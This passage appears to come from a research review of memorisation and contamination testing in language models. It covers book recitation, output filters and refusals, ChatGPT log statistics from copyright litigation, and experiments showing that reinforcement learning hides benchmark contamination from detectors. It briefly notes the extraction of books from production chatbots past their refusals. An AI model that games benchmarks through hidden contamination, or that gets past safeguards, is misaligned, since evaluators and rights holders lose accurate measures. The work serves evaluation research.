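If the further training didn't supply the text, the text was already in the weights, and the original training data must have contained it. But the data may have held it as quotations, reviews and fan pages instead of a copy of the book. Coverage was higher for more popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads.

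To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues searched two public collections of web text for the 50 longest distinct spans from each book. The collections contain 3.71 trillion and 4.51 trillion tokens, and both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 61% of all the spans, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match in either collection.

These are null results too, and they depend heavily on the search procedure. When the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, the share of the longest recited passages they couldn't find fell from about 90% to about 13%. Most of these passages were therefore on the web in slightly altered form. The other 13% may also have been online, because the two collections don't cover the whole web.

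Liu and colleagues still think that some of the models probably trained on complete pirated books. They found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another large pirate collection, and that the three models memorised largely the same words, which suggests that the companies used overlapping sources. Both findings fit their conclusion, but pirate collections would include popular books whether or not a developer used the collections, and three companies that crawled the same web pages might produce models that memorised the same passages.

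Where GPT-4o got the text is also in dispute in court. In a brief defending itself against a group of authors, OpenAI (2026) says it used books from Library Genesis to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but not the later models in the case, including GPT-4o. It trained the later models on public websites, and it acknowledges that at least parts of some, if not all, of the authors' books are on those sites. So GPT-4o could have learned a whole book from the web even if OpenAI never trained it on a file from a pirate library.

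The long recited passages were almost certainly in the training data, in exact or near-exact form. It is less certain that a particular copy of the book was there, and the models' output can't show whether it was.

### The same model before and after post-training

Nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-4o as it was before post-training. But Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 405B before post-training (the base model) and after it (the instruction-tuned model). Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same books.

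The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with spans of up to 2,680 words. After post-training, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. The low end is about what chance produced in the earlier comparison. The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned model further on Murakami, and coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage of two French novels followed the same pattern, although all the further training was in English.

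Training on Murakami's novels can't have put the other authors' text back into the weights, so post-training must have left most of it there. Coverage didn't fully return to the base model's highest level. These results don't show whether post-training erased some passages or the further training failed to bring them out.

This comparison shows that the instruction-tuned Llama had memorised much of the text in these books but rarely produced it. A null result from the instruction-tuned model is therefore good evidence that its users won't see the text, but much weaker evidence that its developer didn't train on it.

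### Refusals and filters

OpenAI describes four ways it tries to stop its models from reciting copyrighted text. It removes duplicates from the training data, adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and screens what the model writes.

The first two measures can stop a model from memorising a text. When they work, a miss correctly indicates that the model hasn't memorised the text, but the text may still have been in the training data. Refusal training and filtering mainly change what the user receives, so they can produce a miss even when the model has memorised the text.

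OpenAI's filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that shows whether a sequence is probably on a list or definitely not on it. Checking every output against all the training data would be impractical, so OpenAI filled the list with sequences that the model was more likely to reproduce in its own tests. This is sensible for a product, but it makes it harder to test whether a text was in the training data, because the filter is most likely to block the passages that would otherwise have given the clearest positive results.

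A blocked answer can be informative if the system reports the reason. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini often returned an empty response with a "recitation" code, the book's title and the position of the match, including for *Sapiens*, *A Game of Thrones* and *The Da Vinci Code*. A program that counts only the words returned would record a miss, although the code indicates that the model had begun to produce text from the book, so some of Gemini's coverage scores are too low.

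Refusals are harder to interpret because a model can decline to quote a famous novel because of its title, whether or not it could have recited a page. A tester should record refusals and blocked answers separately from outputs that fail to match. A chatbot's refusals also don't make extraction impossible. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long parts of books from production chatbots.

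### How often ChatGPT recites in ordinary use

A much-quoted figure for recitation in ordinary use comes from lawsuits against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim recitation, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages it mentions had 29 and 43 words.

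These percentages are shares of all conversations, on any topic. In the authors' case, OpenAI's expert found 14 instances among 95 million outputs from the same 20 million conversations. OpenAI gives the rate as 0.00007%, which is 14 divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of outputs gives about 0.000015%.

The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that the sample is no longer random because OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of it. They also allege that redactions still hide publishers' names and web domains, which makes articles harder to find. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

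The missing tenth of conversations probably doesn't explain the low rate by itself. Recitation would have to be more than 700 times as common in those conversations as in the others to raise the rate to even 0.01%. The filter could explain more of it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. Those logs could give a better estimate of how often the model recited without it.

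Even a perfect sample would say little about membership. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of conversations in which a user sends prompt *x*, *r*(*x*) the probability that the model recites an article in reply, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the filter then blocks it. In simplified form,

$$\text{rate of recitation} = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x)\,\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)$$

The rate will be tiny if few users send prompts that could lead to recitation. Two-thirds of the *Times* articles in the case date from before 1981, and few people ask a chatbot to continue a news story from the 1970s. Suppose one conversation in a million includes a prompt that could lead the model to recite an article. A model that recited every time, with no filter, would do so about 20 times in 20 million conversations, fewer than OpenAI's expert found. A model that receives many such prompts but almost never recites could also produce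 the same rate.

The publishers' experts say that 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles were in the training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). If they are right, and if each of the 24 instances came from a different article, the search of the logs detected only about 0.0004% of the articles in the training data. Failing to find an article in the logs would then multiply the odds that it was in the training data by about 0.999996. Some of the 24 instances may not come from training, because ChatGPT can also copy from a web page it has just opened.

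OpenAI reports that its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no recitation in more than 68,000 outputs. Targeted tests gave higher figures. When the same expert deliberately tried to induce recitation from 19 articles, the models produced 2.3% of the text on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, and some of the models they tested were not available to the public. They got partial recitation from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those.

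OpenAI uses these figures to argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace the articles, much as Meta did with Llama and the plaintiffs' books in the Kadrey case. But a percentage too small to matter to a reader can still be strong evidence that a text was in the training data. In the authors' case, an expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest unbroken excerpt returned was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book. It is also about 50 times the minimum length researchers usually require for a hit, and a match that long is overwhelming evidence that the passage was in the training data.

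## Models deliberately trained on test questions

Outsiders have to guess what GPT-4o was trained on, so when a test finds nothing, they can't be certain whether it missed a question the model was trained on. Some researchers avoid this problem by contaminating an open model themselves. They fine-tune it (train it further on a small dataset) on benchmark questions and answers, and keep similar questions back as matched controls. Then they run the tests an outsider would use, and any training question that a test fails to flag is a known miss.

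### A test that looks for repetitive answers

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposed a contamination test called CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) for people who can see only a model's text. The tester has the model answer a question many times rather than recite it. If the model has memorised an answer, it should give nearly the same one each time, even with random sampling, whereas the wording should vary if it works the answer out.

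Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, ran the test as follows:

1. Give the model a benchmark question and generate one answer by greedy decoding.
2. Generate 50 more answers by sampling at a temperature of 0.8.
3. Cut every answer to its first 100 tokens, and count the edits that would turn each sampled answer into the greedy one.
4. Calculate the share of sampled answers that are close to the greedy one, which for answers of 100 tokens means within five edits.
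5. Flag the question as contaminated if this share is above a threshold.

If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the greedy answer, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>50</sub> are the sampled ones, ED is the number of edits and *l* is the length of the longest answer after cutting, the share is

$$\text{peakedness} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0)\le 0.05\,l\bigr]$$

Dong and colleagues set the threshold at 1%, so one close answer in 50 is enough to flag a question. They tested CDD on models with about 7 billion weights that they had contaminated with programming and arithmetic problems. CDD classified about 71% of cases correctly, compared with only about 50% for a test based on perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is low when the model assigns high probability to the text.

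### Ten copies of a question and no repeated answers

On smaller models, Sela found the opposite ranking. The experiment used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million weights, and the benchmarks MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (Python tasks). For GSM8K and MATH, Sela drew 500 problems at random and split them into 300 for ordinary training, 100 for contamination and 100 kept out of training. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its groups were smaller. The training set held one, five or ten copies of each contaminating problem and its solution, or none for comparison.

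Sela also varied how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In the largest model, Sela's light version of LoRA trained 0.2% as many weights as full fine-tuning, and the heavier version trained about 6% as many.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each test classified correctly for the largest model after three passes through the training set. Guessing would get 50%.

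| Fine-tuning | Copies | GSM8K, CDD | GSM8K, perplexity | HumanEval, CDD | HumanEval, perplexity | MATH, CDD | MATH, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light LoRA | 1 | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Light LoRA | 5 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 56 | 51 | 64 |
| Light LoRA | 10 | 51 | 78 | 50 | 67 | 50 | 73 |
| Heavier LoRA | 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 59 | 51 | 64 |
| Heavier LoRA | 5 | 59 | 100 | 53 | 97 | 53 | 95 |
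| Heavier LoRA | 10 | 92 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Full | 1 | 50 | 100 | 52 | 64 | 50 | 77 |
| Full | 5 | 51 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 51 | 98 |
| Full | 10 | 96 | 100 | 72 | 100 | 51 | 98 |

With one copy of each problem, which the model saw once in each of three passes, CDD was at or near chance in all nine combinations of benchmark and fine-tuning method. With light fine-tuning, CDD stayed at about 50% even with ten copies, while perplexity reached 78% on GSM8K. Sela chose the thresholds after seeing the scores, to favour CDD, so an accuracy of 53% isn't clearly better than guessing. Changing the temperature, the number of samples or the definition of "close" didn't help. But light fine-tuning for 20 passes instead of three raised CDD's accuracy on GSM8K with ten copies to 92%.

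How much a miss lowers the probability of contamination can depend heavily on training details that an outsider won't know. If CDD never flags a clean problem, which fits Sela's GSM8K results, its accuracy of 95.5% after full fine-tuning on ten copies corresponds to a sensitivity of 91%. A miss then lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to about 8%. Under the same assumption, the sensitivity after light fine-tuning on the same ten copies is about 1%, and a miss lowers the probability only to 49.7%.

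CDD's performance depends as much on the benchmark as on the fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it worked on GSM8K but got 51% on MATH with the same model and number of copies. Sela has no clear explanation for the difference. CDD got 83% on MATH after heavier LoRA, so the cause can't simply be that the fine-tuning changed too few weights.

### Learning without memorisation

In one of the contaminating GSM8K problems, a girl has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. After full fine-tuning on ten copies, the model reproduced the benchmark's solution word for word in both its greedy answer and a sampled one, including the correct total of 29. After light fine-tuning on ten copies, it had learned the format of GSM8K solutions but gave a total of 42 in one answer and 38 in the other.

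Sela calls this learning without memorisation. Light fine-tuning cut the training loss from 2.35 to 1.26, which means the average probability of a token rose from about 10% to 28%. Part of that rise came from learning the general style of the problems, but the model also assigned higher probability to the contaminating problems than to ones it had never seen, which is why perplexity could be used to distinguish them. At 28% a token, though, a model will almost never write the same 100 tokens twice, so its answers stay varied and CDD does not detect the contamination.

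Sela uses "memorisation" to mean near-verbatim reproduction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues define it by probability. Under their definition, the lightly fine-tuned model may well have memorised some of the problems, though too weakly to reproduce them.

The crayon answers were also wrong. Sela measured detection but not benchmark scores, so contamination may have done little to help the model in some of the cases CDD missed.

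### How far the small-model results carry over

Sela warns against applying these results to larger models, because CDD worked much better for Dong and colleagues, who also used LoRA. To explain the difference, Sela argues that the absolute number of trained weights determines whether a model can memorise answers. Light LoRA trains about 4 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model but fewer than 800,000 in the 410-million-weight Pythia.

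Sela's data don't entirely fit that explanation. Full fine-tuning of the smallest Pythia trained 70 million weights, yet CDD remained at 50% on GSM8K with ten copies. Heavier LoRA trained only 25 million weights in the largest Pythia, and CDD reached 92%. The size of the underlying model must matter too, as it did in the Hubble experiments. Perplexity perfectly separated seen from unseen problems for the smallest model, so its probabilities contained a signal that was missing from its answers.

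The strong results for perplexity may not carry over to pre-training, either. Sela fine-tuned on a few hundred problems, so the contaminating problems made up a large part of the training set even when each appeared only once. In Hubble's corpus of 500 billion tokens, the loss test barely beat chance on passages that appeared only once. Perplexity also did badly in Dong and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they pooled results from many different models and included reworded solutions, which a test of the original wording can easily miss.

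*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives better evidence that CDD's weakness extends to larger models. Wang, Li and colleagues ran a version of CDD on a contaminated model with 7 billion weights, and its AUROC was only 55.8%. Unlike Sela, they also measured how much the contamination raised the model's scores.

### Reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning

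A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Developers often build one by first fine-tuning an ordinary model on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

Wang and colleagues contaminated the fine-tuning step with questions from six benchmarks, including AIME, OlympiadBench (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They randomly chose half of the questions in each benchmark to add to the training data and kept the other half as controls. For Qwen2.5-7B, they added three copies of each chosen question, with a stronger model's solution, to 10,000 clean examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, they added nine copies to 30,000 clean examples. They then ran a short course of reinforcement learning on clean problems. The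 table shows the average scores on the six benchmarks for both starting models.

| Starting model and fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on clean problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, clean | 38.41% | 40.53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contaminated | 47.23% | 45.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean | 33.25% | 35.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contaminated | 40.68% | 41.68% |

Contamination raised Qwen's average score by 8.82 points compared with clean fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of 7.14 points after reinforcement learning, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. When both models have reinforcement learning, the advantage is 5.02 points. For Llama, the advantage fell from 7.43 points when neither model had reinforcement learning to 6.31 when both did.

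The researchers looked for traces of the contamination without assuming that a tester would have the worked solutions from the training data. They had the model answer each question eight times and measured the probability it assigned to its own answers. The loss test averages over all the tokens in an answer, Min-K% over only the least probable fifth, and Max-K% over the most probable fifth. Their version of LiRA compares the result with that of one other reasoning model, which is much simpler than training many reference models as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues did. They also tried a recitation test, giving the model 80% of each question and checking how much of the rest it produced.

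The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen. The short reinforcement learning run is the one in the table of scores, and the other run was about two and a half times as long.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After the short run | After the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
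| CDD | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Completing the question | 52.8% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The loss, Min-K% and Max-K% tests averaged about 73% before reinforcement learning, and LiRA did considerably better. After the longer run, only LiRA was still clearly above chance. Two of the benchmarks have just 30 questions each, so their results are noisy, but OlympiadBench has 674 and shows the same decline. Min-K% fell there from 69% to 55% and then to 49%.

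The bell-curve formula used for the Hubble results can estimate how much a miss on a single question lowers the probability of contamination. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a miss by LiRA would lower it from 50% to about 33% before reinforcement learning, but only to about 46% after the longer run. A miss by the loss test would lower it to 44% before reinforcement learning and 49.9% after the longer run.

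The recitation test failed from the start, even though contamination had already added almost nine points to the score. This is probably because this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to predict the solution given the question, not the question itself. The loss test gave an AUROC of only 52% when applied to the text of the questions instead of the answers.

The harm that benchmark makers care about is the raised score, and recited or unusually probable text is only a sign of how it came about. In this experiment, reinforcement learning reduced both the score advantage and the signs of memorisation, but it reduced the signs more. Qwen's score advantage shrank by 43%, while the loss test's margin over chance shrank by 56%. The difference was larger for Llama, whose score advantage shrank by only 15% while the test's margin roughly halved, with the AUROC falling from 85% to 68%.

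### Why reinforcement learning weakened the tests

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the model forgot the test questions during later training. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage after reinforcement learning, and when they continued ordinary fine-tuning on clean data instead, the tests still detected the contamination.

The proposed explanation for the effect is clipping, a standard feature of many reinforcement learning methods that limits how much any one attempt can change the model. Before reinforcement learning, the model is already confident in its answers to questions it was trained on, so their probabilities have little room to rise. Its correct answers to unfamiliar questions are more varied, and some are very improbable. Clipping reduces the influence of those improbable answers, so training mostly reinforces the ordinary ones. The model therefore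 gains more confidence on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which closes the gap that the tests rely on.

An experiment with Qwen supports this account. Reinforcement learning lowered the loss test's AUROC from 75.5% to 61.3% with clipping, but only to 73.3% without it. The researchers found a similar difference with a second training method.

The paper's mathematical argument gives weaker support. It assumes that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions, both seen and unseen by the model, whereas the main experiment used clean problems from elsewhere. The argument may also apply to that experiment if the model treats the clean problems and the benchmark questions alike, but the proof doesn't establish this.

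### Contamination as the last step

Wang and colleagues also contaminated finished reasoning models. As a final step, they fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion weights only on the chosen half of the benchmark questions, with worked reasoning. Average scores rose from 48.4% to 60.1% for an 8-billion-weight model from DeepSeek and from 59.8% to 69.2% for a 14-billion-weight one. The other two gained 2.7 and 4.8 points.

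Hardly any test found a clear trace of the training on test questions, even when no reinforcement learning followed. Across ten tests and four models, the average AUROC ranged from 46% to 66%, and most results were close to 50%. The highest came from LiRA on the largest model. CDD scored between 50% and 56%, and the recitation test between 50% and 57%.

The tests failed because training raised the models' confidence about as much on unseen questions as on the ones they were trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on long worked solutions learns ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions, instead of memorising one sequence of words. If so, part of the higher score may reflect skill at this kind of problem, especially since the solutions came from a capable model. A null result doesn't distinguish that skill from recall of particular answers.

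The result also applies only to the comparison between the half of a benchmark that the model had trained on and the half it hadn't. An AUROC near 50% means that the tests couldn't distinguish the two. A developer who wanted a higher score would probably train on the whole benchmark. A tester could then compare the model's score on the benchmark with its score on new problems of the same kind, and might find an unusual advantage on the benchmark even if no test could identify individual training questions.

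### A raised score that disappears and returns

The harm can be hidden for a time. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on another 25 billion tokens of general data. They placed five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python tasks, within the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped when the models reached the copies, then drifted back until the contaminated and clean versions performed about equally. Anyone comparing them at that point would have concluded that the contamination had no effect.

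The researchers then trained both versions on each benchmark's separate training problems, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This training included no test questions, but in nearly every case the contaminated version moved ahead by 2 to 4 points. After fine-tuning, it led only on the contaminated benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning it also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that hadn't leaked, so some of that gain was real.

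These gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the researchers' formula gives each difference a margin of error of plus or minus 3 to 4 points, which doesn't include random variation between training runs. The similar pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single gap, but it isn't a general rule, since the same kind of fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the heavily contaminated models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained.

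### Newer tests

Researchers have started to design tests for models trained with reinforcement learning, with mixed results. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses test questions that enter during reinforcement learning, where existing tests performed close to chance. It introduces Self-Critique, a test that checks whether a model has settled into a narrow line of reasoning, and reports AUROC improvements of up to 30%. In *LaRA* (2026), Gwak, Kwak and colleagues ran Self-Critique on three other models and got scores of 70%, 44% and 42%.

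The researchers' own test, LaRA, examines a model's internal activity as they remove key information from a question or reword it. Across three models, it scored 80% on LIMR, 63% on Eurus and 54% on OLMo. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used through an ordinary chatbot.

Even the 80% is uncertain, because Gwak and colleagues used only 30 training problems and 30 unseen ones per model, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The unseen problems all came from the 2026 AIME, while the training problems came from other collections, so the two sets were not well matched. On LIMR, Min-K% had an AUROC of 26%, meaning that it usually ranked the unseen problems as more likely to be training data. A result so far below chance suggests that the sets differ in difficulty or style, which could also have helped LaRA.

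In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the harm more directly. They make the model answer at once, without any working, and compare its results on the original benchmark with those on a version with different numbers and wording. For example, a problem about a 12-inch stack of six books becomes one about a 15-inch stack of five notebooks. The two problems are equally hard, but an answer remembered from the first is wrong for the second.

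They tried this on two mathematics models whose developers had trained them on the training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Answering without reasoning first, one model got 49% of the original MATH problems right but only 31% of the altered ones. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after the model was trained, it got 23% of the originals and 22% of the altered versions right. The test also detected contamination in two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on reworded test questions and then put through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning was part of their contamination procedure, so it isn't certain that the test would still work after the clean reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues used. The method also requires questions with numbers to change and a model that follows an instruction not to reason.

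Lan and colleagues turn the *p*-value of the difference into a score called contamination confidence. For *p* below about 0.37,

$$C = \frac{B}{B+1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

Here *B* is an upper limit on how strongly the *p*-value can favour contamination, and *C* is the resulting probability of contamination if the tester starts at 50%. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives 71%, and 0.01 gives 89%. For *p*-values above 1/*e* (about 0.37), *C* is fixed at 50%, so *C* can never count against contamination, however well the model does on the altered questions.

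Under the odds rule, a null result can count for more than that. The test flagged all six model-benchmark pairs that Lan and colleagues knew to be contaminated. If the six were independent, the miss rate would be below about 39% with 95% confidence, and with no false positives, a null result would lower the probability of contamination from 50% to 28% or less. But several of the pairs share a model or a benchmark, so they aren't fully independent. The contamination was also deliberate or extensive in all six, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a question that appeared only once in a model's web data.

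## Deleted and paraphrased text, and what counts as absent

Researchers who contaminate a model on purpose know exactly which questions they added. Anyone else who says that a text was absent from the training data must first decide what counts as the same text. A developer may have trained on a copy with one word changed, a rephrased version or a German translation. A failed memorisation test is some evidence against training on the copy with one word changed, but it may be almost no evidence against training on the rephrased version or the translation.

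### Three definitions of membership

The strictest definition counts a text as a member only if the training data contain an exact copy. Developers more often look for shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3, according to Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the GPT-4o study.) In their own definition, a single shared *n*-gram is enough. A text *x* is a member of a dataset *D* if

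$$\text{n-grams}(x)\ \cap \bigcup_{y\in D}\text{n-grams}(y)\ \neq\ \varnothing$$

The third definition, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use, also counts near-duplicates within a chosen number of edits.

The definitions can give different answers for the same sentence. For example, the training data might contain "The ferry to the island leaves the north pier at seven every morning" only with "south" instead of "north". The two versions share the seven words before the change and the five after it. Or the data might contain only a paraphrase, such as "Every day at 7 a.m. a boat sails to the island from the northern jetty".

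| Definition | Data contain the "south pier" version | Data contain the reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | non-member | non-member |
| Shares eight words in a row | non-member | non-member |
| Shares five words in a row | member | non-member |
| Differs by at most one word | member | non-member |

None of the definitions catches the reworded version, although a model could learn the ferry's timetable from it.

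Simple arithmetic connects *n*-grams with edits. Changing one token destroys every *n*-gram that contains it, so the smallest number of changes that can remove all shared *n*-grams from a text of *L* tokens is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{L}{n} \right\rfloor$$

An exact search for a 50-token passage misses a copy with one change. A 10-gram search misses a copy with five evenly spaced changes, and a 5-gram search misses one with ten evenly spaced changes. If the corpus contains only the copy with five changes, the passage is a non-member by the 10-gram definition but a member by a definition that tolerates five edits. Shorter *n*-grams catch more altered copies, but they also match unrelated texts. If five shared words were enough for a match, few ordinary passages would count as absent from a large corpus.

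Even with access to the training data, we still have to define what counts as a text being included. In the talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) imagines an author who goes to court and wins access to a developer's 10 trillion tokens. A text search would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with different capitalisation. Comparing passages by meaning would catch more of these, but Liu considers that too much computation for trillions of tokens.

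### Retraining without the text

Liu and colleagues tested whether deleting a text from the training data stops a model from producing it. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train a model of the GPT-2 design from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. Prompt it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and list the documents for which greedy decoding produces the next 25 tokens exactly.
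3. Delete the listed 50-token passages from the data. The weakest filter deletes only exact copies. Stronger filters delete any 50-token stretch that shares a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed passage.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and repeat the prompts.

The experiment used models with 350 million, 774 million, 1.6 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Before the deletion, the smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813.

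The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the listed passages after exact deletion, and about 1% after the 5-gram filter. Model size made little difference to these shares. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, which had 151,598 passages on its list, the shares correspond to roughly 60,000 and 1,500 completed passages.

Many of the texts that survived the exact filter were altered copies of well-known text. One was the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Deleting that version would leave the ordinary wording wherever else it appeared in the data. Other surviving texts included a dictionary's copyright line, a list of months from a website's archive and a table of bulk discounts. The researchers picked a few surviving texts at random, searched the original data for versions within 20 edits, and found near-duplicates of every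 one.

With stronger filters, famous quotations became rarer among the surviving passages, and predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, became more common. Liu and colleagues checked this impression by giving the same prompts to the original GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of the web text, and by asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro which passages merely continued a pattern. By all three measures, the passages that survived stronger filters were more predictable. The researchers found no case in which a model had independently composed an original passage that matched a deleted one.

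The list contained only passages that the first model could already complete, so these percentages should be far higher than the rate at which a model recites ordinary text it has never seen. The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, half the field's usual minimum, which makes them easier to complete by chance.

The experiment also supports treating a successful recitation as evidence that the passage was in the training data. Deleting exact copies stopped the model from completing at least 60% of the passages, and deleting all text that shared five tokens in a row with them stopped it from completing 99%. Some of those failures may have other causes, since the five-token filter must also have deleted unrelated text that happened to share a phrase. Most of the completions still seem to have depended on the passage itself or something close to it.

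### Recall and reconstruction

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found in 2024 that a model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it. They gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights part of a list of medical abbreviations. It correctly wrote out the full name of a liver enzyme, then gave the next abbreviation and its meaning. The exact sequence appeared only once in the Pile, so the model seemed to have memorised it from that one occurrence. But a copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same text.

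The earlier copy had presumably learned the abbreviations from other medical texts. The result therefore shows that the model wasn't recalling this particular sequence, though it may have been recalling similar lists. The usual prefix-suffix test would have counted the output as extraction in either case.

A single recitation can also combine recall with reconstruction. Most models with about 7 billion weights can complete the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which describes the Dursleys as "perfectly normal, thank you very much". While a model processed the prompt, the Stanford researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from an unrelated prompt, and checked which output tokens changed. The word "thank" depended on the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". The researchers suggest that a model may memorise information about only some tokens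 and fill in the others with its general knowledge of language.

If a model can fill gaps in a passage it has only partly retained, whether a test gets a hit depends partly on how easy those gaps are to fill. Suppose two passages appear equally often in the training data, and the model has retained about half the tokens of each. It may complete the one written in stock phrases but fail on the one with an odd word in the middle. An exact-match test would then miss the more distinctive passage, which is often the one an author or benchmark maker cares about.

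Reconstruction also complicates attempts to delete text from a finished model. Developers rarely retrain a large model from scratch, so researchers have created "unlearning" methods, which adjust the weights to suppress specific content. The Stanford group applied three of these methods to models that had memorised 90 sequences of at least 50 tokens. Starting the prompt at a different point in the sequence, or changing a few words, increased the length of the reproduced text by 10 to 15 tokens. A tester who used only the original prompts would have overestimated how much the methods removed.

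### Producing a text from damaged copies

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make a model recite a text that no ordinary search would find in its training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, on altered versions of recent texts. The main targets, each about 250 tokens long, were an excerpt from a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post about tokens and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. The researchers created 2,000 altered versions of each target, although most setups needed fewer than 1,000.

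They altered the texts in three ways:

- Chunks: each version contained only a short stretch of the target, surrounded by random tokens.
- Dropouts: random tokens replaced some of the target's tokens, at different places in each version.
- Case flips: letters switched randomly between capitals and lower case, so that the model received different tokens for the same words.

Most models failed with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with 100. Dropouts worked best. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, could complete the target word for word after training on versions in which half the tokens were random. Case flips were also generally effective. Larger models tended to do better with all the methods.

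Dropouts succeed because, even with half the tokens replaced, the correct token still appears at each position in about half of the versions. The random replacements are spread over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so no single wrong token appears often. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give the correct token a probability of about 50%, far above that of any other token. Greedy decoding would then reproduce the whole text. Sampling at the ordinary temperature would produce the correct 125-token suffix with a probability of only 0.5<sup>125</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>-38</sup>, so almost anyone who sampled from the same model would get a null result.

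Under the table's definitions, the target can be a non-member even though someone made every training example from it. If every other token is replaced with a random one, no two consecutive tokens of the target survive, though replacing tokens at irregular intervals leaves some longer runs. A version with about 125 changes is also not a near-duplicate at any normal tolerance. Case flips are easier to catch, because a search that ignores capitals would find them.

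Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is not the choice of *n* or similarity measure but that none of the definitions includes where a training text came from. Nobody could create the altered versions without having the original.

### Does recitation still prove membership?

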